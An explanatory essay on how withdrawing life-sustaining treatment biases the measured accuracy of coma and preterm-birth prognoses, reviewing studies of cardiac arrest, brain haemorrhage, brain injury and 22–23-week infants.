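The test that doctors trust most measures somatosensory evoked potentials. A technician stimulates a nerve at the wrist and records whether the brain's cortex responds about 20 milliseconds later. When the response is absent on both sides, the cortex is probably badly damaged. The 2006 guideline put the false positive rate at 0.7% (0–3.7%).

That trust makes the test hard to evaluate. According to Sandroni and D'Arrigo, its results are more likely to influence decisions about withdrawing treatment than a clinical examination or a recording of brain waves. Amorim, Ghassemi and colleagues (2018) tried to correct for this in *Estimating the False Positive Rate of Absent Somatosensory Evoked Potentials*. They pooled 35 studies in which 2,133 patients had the test. The response was absent in 594 patients, 14 of whom had a good outcome. Only 14 of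 the 35 studies contained enough information to estimate how often doctors had withdrawn treatment from patients with absent responses. The mean rate was 80% and the median was 100%, so in at least half of those studies doctors withdrew treatment from practically every patient with an absent response, which left almost no chance of finding that the test was wrong.

After adjusting for a withdrawal rate of 80%, Amorim and colleagues estimated a false positive rate of 7.7% (4–13%), eleven times the guideline's figure. At that rate, about 1 in 13 of the patients who would recover with continued treatment would have an absent response. By the formula given earlier, 80% withdrawal would lower the measured rate from the true 7.7% to about 1.6%.

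The estimate depends on what we assume about the patients whose treatment stopped. If the 80% figure held across all the studies, doctors kept treating about 119 of the 594 patients, and 14 of those (12%) recovered. But doctors may have kept treating them because they were young or because their other signs were better. In that case, the patients whose treatment stopped would have had less than a 12% chance of recovery, and adjusting as if the two groups were alike would overstate the error rate.

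Rothstein (2019), in *SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest*, challenged the estimate on different grounds, disputing all 14 recoveries. The researchers who had reported three of them later withdrew the claim because of technical difficulties. In several others, electrical noise made the recording unreadable, or the published trace showed a weak response where the report had described none. One patient had attempted hanging, and the neck injury could have blocked the signal from reaching the brain. Rothstein also cited autopsies of seven patients with absent responses, all of whom had widespread death of cortical tissue. Rothstein argued that the false positive rate approaches zero once such confounders are removed.

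Some of these objections are strong, and the autopsies are useful because they do not depend on what happened after withdrawal. Others are weaker, such as Rothstein's suggestion that some patients may have been extremely cold when they were found. The cortical response does disappear when the body cools to between 20 and 25 °C, but one of those recordings came 84 hours after the arrest, long after doctors would have corrected the patient's temperature.

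A misread test also counts as an error for the patient. If doctors withdraw treatment because a colleague mistook noise for an absent response, the error matters even if a cleaner recording would have been accurate. Rothstein cites a study in which four experienced neurologists, reading recordings independently, were on average right about only 63% of the patients who did badly. In another, five specialists reached only moderate agreement on whether the response was present. Rothstein's figure describes the test under ideal conditions, but families need to know how accurate it is in their own hospital.

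Rothstein also reviews each patient who recovered in detail, but counts the patients who died after an absent response as correct predictions without such a review. Some of their recordings were presumably noisy too. Mertens and colleagues favor the adjusted figure and ask researchers to allow for it when they evaluate new tests.

### The 2019 standards

The American Heart Association's *Standards for Studies of Neurological Prognostication in Comatose Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (Geocadin et al., 2019) judged the overall quality of existing studies to be low and said that confidence in the predictors should therefore be low too. Geocadin and colleagues warned that withdrawing life support after a mistaken prognosis can also bias clinical studies of other treatments, because it adds deaths that the treatment under study had no chance to prevent. They asked researchers to keep test results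 from the treating team where possible, and to report when and why life support was withdrawn.

Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*, reviewed 221 studies published up to the end of 2022. The researchers mentioned self-fulfilling prophecy in 109 of them, and in 43 they also described an attempt to reduce it. Only 27 studies reported the rate of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. The treating team was unaware of the test results in 25, or 11%, about the same share as in the older review that Mertens and colleagues cite. Many of these studies predate the standards, so these counts are better evidence of the state of the literature than of whether the standards worked.

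### Brain haemorrhage

Doctors who treat bleeding inside the brain faced the same problem, and some described it earlier and more bluntly. In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker and colleagues (2001) studied 87 patients. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors had withdrawn support. Once the researchers included withdrawal in their statistical model, none of the other variables, such as the size of the bleed, helped predict who died. They also surveyed their neurology and neurosurgery colleagues, whose forecasts tended to be too pessimistic.

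The model result is less conclusive than it sounds, because withdrawal is almost always followed by death. It will therefore dominate any model that includes it, even if every patient would have died anyway. Becker and colleagues had better evidence in the individual patients who had a reasonable outcome after aggressive treatment, despite belonging to categories traditionally considered hopeless.

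In the same year, Hemphill and colleagues published *The ICH Score*, which became one of the most widely used scores for intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH). It adds up points for level of consciousness, the volume and location of the bleed, blood in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, and an age of 80 or over. Among the 152 patients used to build it, the share who died within 30 days was 0%, 13%, 26%, 72%, 97% and 100% for scores of 0 to 5 respectively. Only six patients had a score of 5, so even if nobody had withdrawn treatment, the 95% interval for their chance of survival would reach 46%. The study counted any death by day 30, whether or not it followed a decision to stop treatment.

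In *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Hemphill and colleagues (2004) then studied how much such decisions matter, using the records of 8,233 patients in 234 Californian hospitals. A do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. The share of patients who received one within 24 hours of admission ranged from 0% to 70% across hospitals. If a hospital used these orders 10% more often than another with a similar mix of patients, its patients had 13% higher odds of dying there.

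The orders did not fully account for this. Hemphill and colleagues suspected that hospitals that wrote many early orders also treated patients less aggressively in other ways. If so, a pessimistic forecast can affect patients even when nobody formally withdraws treatment, and a researcher who excluded only the recorded withdrawals would miss this effect. The study's main weakness is that discharge records do not include the size of the bleed or a measure of consciousness, so hospitals with many early orders may have had sicker patients.

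### What doctors knew, and why the figures survived

Accuracy figures hid the size of the problem, but the mechanism was known. Becker and colleagues named it in the title of a 2001 paper. According to Sandroni and D'Arrigo, the 2006 guideline also acknowledged it, but often rated evidence as high quality even when treating doctors had known the test results.

Young knew about the problem but still recommended the 2006 guideline's criteria in 2009. He had co-written both the guideline and the 2008 study in which two marked patients woke up. Alongside his recommendation, he warned readers to look out for studies in which doctors had withdrawn support because of the test under evaluation, and he advised caution about the motor sign in cooled patients.

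There are three likely reasons. The published rates were actual counts, whereas any correction required an assumption about patients who had died. The evidence scale did not mark down studies in which the treating doctors knew the test results. Doctors also needed a number, since Young writes that a test should have a false positive rate near zero before anyone relies on it to withdraw support. A guideline that gave the rate as unknown would have been hard to use at the bedside.

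The European panel whose review supplied the later figures in the table changed the scale in 2014. The panel rated a study's limitations as serious if the treating team knew the test result, and as very serious if the team had used the result to decide whether to withdraw life support. It also advised against using the motor sign alone.

None of these cohorts can show how many of the patients who died would have recovered with continued treatment. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn does not solve this. In a French study, *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) reported that their team's forecasts were 84.3% accurate when it had used six or more kinds of test. The figure fell to 73.5% when they excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn or whose records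 were unclear about this. Most patients with a poor prognosis had treatment withdrawn, so the exclusion mainly removed forecasts of a poor outcome. Accuracy could have fallen even if every one of those forecasts was right, so the drop does not show that the original figure was inflated. None of the remaining patients with a poor prognosis had a favourable outcome after a year.

Some further reassuring evidence comes from *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, which describes a hospital where doctors kept treating some patients despite poor test results. These patients left hospital still unconscious, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. The hospital usually waited at least seven days and combined several tests before deciding, so its record does not show that decisions made sooner from a single sign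 are reliable.

If the 80% withdrawal rate in Amorim and colleagues' review held throughout, doctors stopped treating about 475 of the 594 patients with absent responses. The records don't show whether none of those 475 would have recovered with continued treatment or dozens would have. Enrolling more patients under the same practice would add to the 475 without reducing this uncertainty. To reduce it, researchers need hospitals where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, or experts willing to judge what would otherwise have happened to each patient who died.

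## Comparisons between hospitals and countries that act differently on the same prognosis

Some hospitals rarely withdraw treatment, and in some countries law or custom discourages it. Comparing these places with others shows how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from people acting on it. Suppose two hospitals each see 100 patients with the same sign of a poor prognosis. The first treats 20 of them and the second treats all 100. If treatment saves 30% of those who receive it and nobody survives without it, 6% of patients survive at the first hospital and 30% at the second. A doctor at the first hospital who forecasts 6% survival is right, but survival is that low mostly because the hospital chose to treat only one patient in five.

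This inference requires the two hospitals to have similar patients and to give similar care apart from the decision in question. If the first hospital receives sicker patients, or the second has better surgeons, survival would differ even if both treated everyone. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

### Severe brain injury in six Canadian trauma centres

Canadian researchers compared six major trauma centres, using hospital records from 2005 and 2006. They randomly selected 120 ventilated patients with severe traumatic brain injury from each centre. Of the 720 patients, 228 died in hospital, and the share who died ranged from 10.8% to 44.2% across centres. Withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy preceded 70% of the deaths overall, but 45% at one centre and 87% at another.

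The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, pupil reaction and level of consciousness on arrival. Across centres, the odds of death still ranged from 0.61 to 1.55 times the average, and the odds of withdrawal from 0.42 to 2.40 times. The admitting centre explained more of the variation in withdrawal than all of those patient characteristics combined.

The raw counts give a rough idea of how many of these deaths depended on the decision to withdraw treatment. At the centre with the highest mortality, 53 patients died, 46 of them after withdrawal. At the centre where withdrawal accounted for the smallest share of deaths, 40 died, 18 of them after withdrawal. The first centre had 28 more deaths after withdrawal but only 13 more deaths in total. If the two groups of patients were alike, about 15 of those 28 would have died in hospital anyway, and the other 13 would have left alive, though not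 necessarily in good condition. This is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate, because it compares only two centres and adjusts for nothing.

In *Variability in withdrawal of life-sustaining therapies*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Shemie and Fontela objected that the researchers had adjusted only for patients' condition on arrival. Doctors also learn from later events, such as rising pressure inside the skull or a failed operation, and the study had no data on either. The researchers replied that withdrawal already varied widely in the first three days, which they considered too early for an accurate prognosis. In that period, withdrawal preceded 30% of deaths at one centre and 93% at another.

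The reply makes it more likely that doctors' habits mattered, but it does not rule out differences between patients, because some injuries become hopeless within hours. The researchers also acknowledged that religious beliefs and personal preferences might vary by region. If so, some of the variation reflects what families wanted and need not involve a mistaken prognosis, though those choices would still affect the mortality figures.

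### Infants born at 22 and 23 weeks

Doctors who deliver an extremely premature infant must decide almost immediately whether to attempt treatment, and many base the decision mainly on the length of the pregnancy. *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports on 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. The study counted infants as actively treated if they received any potentially lifesaving intervention after birth, such as help with breathing. All the infants who received no such intervention died within a day.

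| Week of birth | Actively treated | Survival among all live births | Survival among treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

Since no untreated infant survived, survival among all live births is roughly the treatment rate multiplied by survival among treated infants. At 22 weeks, 22.1% of infants were treated and 23.1% of those survived, so survival among all live births was 5.1%. Parents who hear "5%" may conclude that treatment almost never works, although nearly a quarter of treated infants survived. Rysavy and colleagues warn that statistics from places that treat few infants may seem to justify withholding treatment in future, which they call a "self-fulfilling" prognosis. By 25 weeks, nearly every infant receives treatment, so survival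 is almost the same among all live births as among treated infants.

Four hospitals treated no infants born at 22 weeks, while five treated every infant born from 22 to 26 weeks. Among infants born at 22 or 23 weeks, the hospital's treatment rate accounted for 78% of the variation in survival between hospitals, after adjustment for characteristics such as birth weight and sex.

The 78% refers only to variation between hospitals. The hospital of birth accounted for about 13% of all the variation in survival at 22 and 23 weeks, and the rest was between infants in the same hospital. When Rysavy and colleagues included treatment rates in their model, the 13% fell to about 3%. Treatment policy therefore explains most of the difference in survival rates between hospitals, but much less of why one infant lives and another dies. The hospital of birth also accounted for about 3% of the variation at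 25 weeks, when almost every hospital treats every infant.

Treated infants already had some advantages over untreated infants before treatment began. Among those born at 22 weeks, 28% of treated infants had been exposed before birth to steroids, which help prepare a fetus for early delivery, compared with 5% of untreated infants. Treated infants were also slightly heavier. If doctors had treated the untreated infants, fewer than 23% might therefore have survived. But doctors give steroids when they intend to treat the infant, so part of the advantage came from their own earlier decision.

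Treatment was also more common for infants born in the last two days of week 22 or 23 than for those born earlier in the same week. Rysavy and colleagues suggest that doctors and families "round up" gestational age to the next week. Estimates of gestational age are usually uncertain by at least five days, so some of these infants probably differed more in recorded age than in maturity.

Care also differed in ways unrelated to the decision to start treatment. Among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival ranged from 42% to 70%. Some of this variation may come from experience. *Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies and outcomes*, a French study, started from the hypothesis that units which treat more of the earliest-born infants gain skills that also help those born later. If so, a hospital that never treats infants born at 22 weeks might get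 poor results when it first tries, and take those results as confirmation that it was right not to treat these infants.

### What active centres achieve, and whom they count

The review *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* reports survival of 50–70% for infants born at 22 weeks in single centres that treat nearly all of them. That is two to three times the 23.1% among treated infants in the American network, so the decision to treat cannot fully explain the difference. These centres may have more skill and start preparing before birth, or they may see infants with better prospects.

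Selection can begin before an infant is born. A specialist centre may receive women whose pregnancies have lasted long enough for an ambulance transfer and a course of steroids, while the most fragile infants are stillborn or die elsewhere. Survival figures for infants admitted to intensive care also leave out deaths in the delivery room. Rysavy and colleagues included delivery-room deaths but did not have enough data on stillbirths. The French researchers addressed this by starting with fetuses alive when the mother reached hospital, and classified units by how many of those fetuses they went on to admit to neonatal intensive care.

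Comparisons between whole regions or countries are less distorted by patient transfers, because a transfer between two hospitals in the same region does not change the region's total. The review describes a Swedish study of all births at 22 to 26 weeks from 2004 to 2007, in which deaths around the time of birth ranged from 22% to 46% between regions. The variation was wide at 22 to 24 weeks, when doctors disagree about treatment, and absent at 25 and 26. This pattern fits a difference in policy better than a difference in mothers' health, because sicker mothers in some regions would probably have produced differences at every gestational age.

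The gap between countries can be even larger. Rysavy and colleagues cite national studies in which survival among infants born at 23 weeks was 1% in France and 52% in Sweden. A French doctor and a Swedish doctor who each quoted their own country's figure would both have been accurate. Biological differences between the infants are unlikely to explain a fifty-fold gap, but the two health systems differed in more than their willingness to treat.

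### Cardiac arrest where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

In places where doctors keep treating comatose cardiac arrest patients despite a sign of poor prognosis, researchers can directly count how often the sign is wrong. Much of this evidence comes from South Korea. Withdrawing life-sustaining treatment was illegal there until February 2018 unless doctors had confirmed brain death, and *Temporal Evolution of Optic Nerve Sheath Diameter/Eyeball Ratio on CT and MRI* reports that it has remained uncommon since.

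*External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry of 1,373 patients, only 12 of whom had treatment withdrawn. It excluded those 12 and studied 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day without sedatives or muscle relaxants. Six months later, 108 of the 660 had a good outcome, meaning they were independent in daily life and had no more than moderate disability. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the same definition of a good outcome in a study of 130 patients at one Korean hospital.

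In Italy, Scarpino, Lolli and colleagues (*Neurophysiological and neuroradiological test for early poor outcome (Cerebral Performance Categories 3–5)*, 2019) followed 346 patients whose doctors did not consider a poor prognosis grounds for withdrawing treatment, except after brain death. The team tested patients within 24 hours of cardiac arrest, earlier than most Korean teams did.

The table shows the number of errors among patients who took the test and had a good outcome. An EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

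| Sign of poor prognosis | Youn and colleagues, Korea | Park and colleagues, Korea | Scarpino and colleagues, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 0 of 71 | 6 of 62 | – |
| No cortical response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 18 | – | 0 of 88 |
| Worst EEG patterns | 0 of 43 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 88 |
| High neuron-specific enolase (NSE) | 3 of 56 (above 60) | 0 of 62 (above 144) | – |
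| Brain damage on CT | 9 of 99 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 88 |
| Brain damage on MRI | 0 of 50 | 1 of 58 | – |

Amorim and colleagues estimated that the cortical response test has a false positive rate of 7.7% after adjusting for withdrawal. If that were the true rate in Italy, the chance of seeing no errors among 88 patients who recovered would be about 1 in 1,000. Scarpino and colleagues chose their cut-offs to give zero errors on these same patients, which normally makes a result look better than it is. That matters less here because their cut-off included everyone with no response on either side, so if even one such patient had recovered, no cut-off could have given zero errors.

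The Italian teams repeated each recording and counted a response as absent only if the signal had reached an earlier point on its way to the cortex. Their result therefore supports Rothstein's view that the test is very accurate when specialists do it well.

**EEG.** The worst patterns also produced no errors, but the studies defined them differently. Youn and colleagues included a "suppressed" EEG, one with very little activity, recorded at least 24 hours after the arrest. Scarpino and colleagues did not count suppression among the worst patterns, presumably because someone with a suppressed EEG on the first day recovered.

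The two Korean studies report different results for patients with no pupil or corneal reflexes. Sedation is one possible reason. Park and colleagues' hospital kept patients deeply sedated for 72 hours. Nurses tested reflexes after the sedatives had stopped, but the researchers accept that some effect may have remained. The nurses also used an ordinary torch, which makes a weak pupil reaction easy to miss. Whatever the cause, 6 of 62 patients recovered despite a sign that doctors often treat as near-certain evidence of a poor outcome.

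The accuracy of NSE and CT depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. Youn and colleagues found errors even at an NSE level of 60 micrograms per litre, nearly twice the 2006 guideline's threshold. They needed a threshold of 88 to eliminate errors, while Park and colleagues needed 144. For CT, Scarpino and colleagues in Italy and Park and colleagues in Korea both measured the contrast between grey and white matter, where a lower ratio suggests more damage. Scarpino and colleagues found no errors below 1.21, but Park and colleagues needed a threshold of 1.09. A threshold that produced no errors in one hospital would therefore probably have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for some patients who recovered in another. Youn and colleagues instead used a radiologist's judgement of swelling, mostly from scans taken on the first day, and 9% of the patients who recovered had a scan that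 looked bad.

A weak motor response was by far the least reliable sign. Youn and colleagues defined it as abnormal bending of the limbs in response to pain, or any worse response. They reported a specificity of 69%, which would mean a false positive rate of 31%, but their counts imply a rate of 55%, since 59 of the 108 patients who recovered had the sign. They appear to have divided by the wrong total, much as some of the studies behind the 2006 guideline did. They correctly conclude that doctors should use the sign only to decide whom to test further.

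### Combining signs, and the limits of a zero

No pair of signs wrongly predicted a poor outcome in either Korean study. That supports the current European guideline, under which doctors need at least two unfavourable signs before they consider a poor outcome likely. But the samples for some pairs were tiny. For an absent cortical response combined with high NSE, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in Youn and colleagues' study runs from 0% to 31%.

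In a German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days, 33 of whom had a good outcome a year later. In the first week, one of those 33 had both a highly malignant EEG and absent reflexes, which are signs of a poor prognosis, but both signs had gone by the second week. Each sign on its own also wrongly predicted a poor outcome more often in the first week, when absent reflexes were wrong for 5 of 29 patients who recovered and EEG for 2 of 19. With the latest results from the first two weeks, reflexes were wrong for 1 of 33 and EEG for none of 20, so a hospital that decides whether to withdraw treatment on day four would act on the less accurate results.

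Despite its title, the study by Goetze and colleagues took place where doctors sometimes withdrew treatment. It excluded patients whose treatment had stopped within 28 days. They argue that this did little harm to the study because the excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly with continued treatment. A model fitted to the remaining patients gave 27 of 30 excluded patients at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

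This is reassuring about the typical excluded patient, but it assumes that the signs have the meaning the model assigns to them, which is the point at issue. The exclusions also removed most of the useful evidence on the cortical response. The response was absent in 48% of the excluded patients who had the test, but in only 3 of the 61 patients with a usable recording who stayed in the study. Korea and Italy therefore provide a much better test of that sign.

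The timing of assessment affects the recorded outcome as well as the signs. In Italy, 34 patients had a good outcome when they left hospital, but 88 did six months later. A study that stopped at discharge would have counted predictions of a poor outcome as correct for at least 54 patients who later recovered, even though nobody had withdrawn treatment.

### Less intensive care, and survival with severe disability

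A ban on withdrawal does not guarantee equal treatment. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on prognosis after brain injury, points out that patients expected to do badly may not receive surgery, pressure monitoring or other intensive care. Korean doctors knew most of the test results, and a team that expects a patient to die may treat a later infection less aggressively. For this reason, Youn and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy.

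This concern has two partial answers. In Italy, the results of the EEG, CT and nerve tests did not affect how doctors managed the patients. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* also reports that every patient in another Korean cohort received continued intensive care, and that deaths occurred despite maximal treatment. If some patients with a bad sign received worse care, this could only have hidden wrong predictions of a poor outcome. The recoveries after high NSE, a bad CT scan or absent reflexes are therefore solid evidence against relying on those signs alone, but the zero errors recorded for other signs could still be a slight undercount.

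Most of the Korean patients who were unconscious on day four did badly even with continued treatment. Within six months, 451 of the 660 had died and another 76 were in a coma or a vegetative state. Doctors who predict a poor outcome for such patients are usually right, and the hidden errors concern a minority of patients.

Continued treatment also leaves some people alive in conditions they might have refused. Six months after their arrests, 68 of the 346 Italian patients were in a coma or a vegetative state, and 35 more were severely disabled and dependent on others. These 103 patients outnumbered the 88 who had recovered well.

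The pattern among premature infants is milder. Of every 100 infants born at 22 weeks who received treatment, about 23 survived to follow-up at around age two. Of the 23, about 15 had no severe impairment, and 9 had neither moderate nor severe impairment. Hospitals that treated more infants had more survivors both with and without impairments. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals that treated fewer infants were more pessimistic about survival or more worried about disability. Better survival figures could correct pessimism about survival, but they would not settle how a family should weigh the risk of disability.

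## Estimates of what would have happened if treatment had continued

Comparing hospitals can show that withdrawing treatment affects survival, but not which of the patients who died would have recovered. At one hospital in Pittsburgh, 26% of 2,391 comatose cardiac arrest patients regained consciousness and left hospital alive. According to *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), the figure would have been 86% if everyone whose outcome was uncertain had recovered with continued treatment. Based on records alone, the share who would have recovered could be anywhere between these two figures, a range too wide to help a doctor or a researcher.

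Researchers can estimate how often the prognosis changed the outcome in two ways. They can show each patient's records to experts and ask what would have happened if treatment had continued, which assumes that experts know how such patients do when treated. Or they can find a similar patient whose doctors kept treating and use that patient's outcome, which assumes that the records contain every important difference between the two patients. Both assumptions are doubtful, but experts are probably too pessimistic and matching probably overestimates how well patients would have done, so it helps to compare the results.

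### Thirty-eight experts and 1,431 deaths

Elmer and colleagues used a registry of adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and mid-2022. They excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment solely because of an advance directive, since that decision does not depend on a prognosis. Of the remaining 2,391 patients, 620 left hospital conscious, which the study counted as a good outcome even if they were dependent on others. Another 340 became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive, which it counted as an observed poor outcome. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left it uncertain whether they could have recovered.

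The 38 experts, from several countries, reviewed these deaths on video calls in groups of three or four. A presenter went through each case with the original brain scans and EEGs, and looked up further details when an expert asked. Each expert independently estimated the probability that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life-sustaining therapy had continued. They chose from seven options, ranging from no chance to more likely than not. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates, about three for each patient.

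| Chance of recovery | All experts below this | Experts divided | All experts at or above this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's main figure combines the last two columns of the first row. In 913 of the 1,431 deaths (63.8%), at least one expert thought the patient had a 1% or higher chance of recovery. Elmer and colleagues chose 1% because medical professionals in an earlier survey had considered that chance clinically relevant.

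### What the 63.8% means

The median estimated chance of recovery was below 1%, so the 63.8% figure is not the share of these patients who would have recovered. The table shows roughly how many recoveries the estimates imply. If we use the lowest value that fits the most pessimistic expert's answer for each patient, about 6 of the 1,431 would have recovered. The most optimistic expert's answers imply at least 37 recoveries. A generous calculation, using the highest value in each of the optimist's ranges and 50% for everyone given more than 10%, gives about 154, or 11%.

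A figure based on "at least one expert" also rises with the number of experts. Suppose three experts answered independently, each with a 29% chance of choosing 1% or more for any patient. At least one would do so in 64% of cases, even if all the patients were equally ill. All three would do so in only about 2% of cases. Elmer and colleagues found that all three did so in 15.9%, so the experts were probably responding to real differences between patients. They still disagreed a great deal, with answers at least two steps apart on the seven-step scale in 46% of cases.

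The abstract describes all 1,431 deaths as following withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy, but only 867 followed withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, half of them within 15 hours. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors may have withheld treatments such as kidney support from patients they expected to do badly. Doctors may have done so for some of these patients, but others presumably died despite full treatment and not because of a forecast.

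Including them could raise or lower the headline figure. Experts would have lowered it if they thought that failing organs made recovery impossible, and raised it if they thought mainly about the brain. Elmer and colleagues report that experts disagreed about equally often regardless of how the patient had died. If so, the share for the 867 withdrawal deaths alone is between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of the 227 unanimous cases were among them.

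The experts also knew that each patient had died, and hindsight tends to make a death look inevitable. Their beliefs came partly from studies that this problem distorts and partly from work in hospitals where patients with bad signs rarely had the chance to recover. These influences would lower their estimates, so even the 518 patients whom every expert considered hopeless may include some who would have recovered. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outside experts. They may have been inclined to agree with familiar decisions, or the outside experts may have been less certain because they did not know the hospital.

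The answer scale could have had the opposite effect. Five of the seven options were above 1%, and Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have felt they should use the whole range.

To check the experts' judgement, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and concealed their outcomes. No expert put any of these patients' chance of recovery at 25% or less. This was probably an easy test, because the experts saw information from the whole hospital stay, and these patients had woken up by the end of it. The check did not include patients who stayed unconscious despite continued treatment, so it did not test how often the experts see a chance of recovery where there is none. When the same experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers barely changed, though this does not establish that the answers were correct.

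### How propensity matching works

The statistical approach usually relies on a propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that doctors will withdraw treatment from a patient, given recorded characteristics such as age and severity of injury. Researchers pair each patient who died after withdrawal with one who had a similar score but whose doctors continued treatment. If 20% of the second group recovered, the researchers estimate that about 20% of the first group would have recovered had treatment continued.

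Matching patients on their records fails if doctors base their decisions on something the records do not contain. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them have begun to cough or stir, which nobody has written down. With continued treatment, 20 of those 50 would recover, but only 2 of the other 50 would. Doctors notice the difference and withdraw treatment only from the second group. A researcher matching on the records finds that 40% of the patients who stayed on treatment recovered and concludes that withdrawal prevented 20 recoveries, when it prevented 2.

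### Early withdrawal after cardiac arrest

One group of researchers applied this method to data from a resuscitation trial at 151 North American hospitals between 2007 and 2009. Of the 4,265 patients still alive an hour after reaching hospital, doctors withdrew treatment from 919 within about three days because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers matched 916 of these patients to a comparison group using propensity scores based on age, medical history, heart rhythm, length of resuscitation, hospital and other factors. In the comparison group, 226 patients (25%) survived to leave hospital, and 149 (16%) left with at most moderate disability.

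Extrapolating to the United States, the researchers estimated that doctors withdraw treatment this early from about 9,200 patients a year. If 25% of those patients would have survived with continued treatment, early withdrawal causes about 2,300 deaths a year. Nearly 1,500 of these patients would have had a favourable recovery, and more than 800 would have survived with more serious disability.

However, the data did not include details of patients' neurological condition. Some of the comparison patients may have woken within hours, and doctors do not withdraw treatment for a poor neurological prognosis from someone who is awake. That would make the 16% too high, perhaps by a lot. A second method, which did not pair patients, gave almost the same estimate. The researchers saw this as strengthening the result, but both methods used the same data, which lacked those neurological details.

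Doctors withdrew treatment from some comparison patients after the third day, and these patients' deaths bias the estimate in the other direction, lowering it. The estimate therefore describes what might happen if doctors waited at least three days before withdrawing treatment, not if they never withdrew it.

May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019), in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, found similar results in 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals. Doctors withdrew treatment early from 459 of them. In the matched group, 21% had a good outcome, and the researchers predicted that 19% of the 459 would have had one if treatment had continued. The second data set makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance, but both studies may have the same bias.

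The Pittsburgh records give a more direct reason to worry about early decisions. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients with good outcomes took more than 91 hours to wake up. Yet Elmer and colleagues' experts gave lower estimates to patients who had died within 72 hours. This may be partly because most of the organ-failure deaths happened in that period.

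### Severe brain injury

*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) used propensity matching on data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. The data covered 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). Ninety patients had died after doctors withdrew treatment, in half of cases within 5.4 days of the injury. Sanders and colleagues found matches for 80 of them. The other ten were presumably among the oldest and most severely injured patients, hardly any of whom received continued treatment, so the results do not apply to those ten.

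Six months after injury, 31 of the 56 comparison patients with known outcomes (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence, meaning they could spend eight hours a day without help. They made up at least 8 of the 56 patients, or 14%. If the 80 matched patients had done equally well, about 36 would have been alive at six months, including at least 11 who were at least partly independent.

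Patients' prospects depended heavily on their propensity scores. Among survivors with scores below 27%, about half or more were partly independent at six months. Nobody with a score between 27% and 70% was, although two of them had become independent by twelve months.

The best recoveries therefore came from pairs in which withdrawal had seemed unlikely, but these are also the pairs where matching is hardest to trust. If a model estimates a 10% chance of withdrawal for a patient and doctors withdraw treatment anyway, they may have known something the model did not include, such as a sudden deterioration or the patient's wishes.

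American researchers also found evidence of late recovery without relying on matching. They followed 79 patients who were still in a vegetative state two weeks after a moderate or severe brain injury. Within a year, 62 had regained consciousness, though only 14 of the 56 with available data had regained orientation, such as knowing where they were. These patients had already survived two weeks, so their results cannot show what would have happened to patients who died in the first few days.

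In January 2026 Shawn Eagle and colleagues published a matched study that followed more than 500 patients with severe brain injury at one Pittsburgh hospital for two years. UPMC (2026), the hospital's parent organisation, announced that more than one in three critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if their treatment had continued. This claim seems to be based on a narrower figure. Troy (2026), in *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury*, reports that about 38% of patients who needed round-the-clock help at three months became partly independent within two years. That figure excludes patients who had died by three months or had already regained some independence, so it is not an estimate for all the patients whose treatment stopped.

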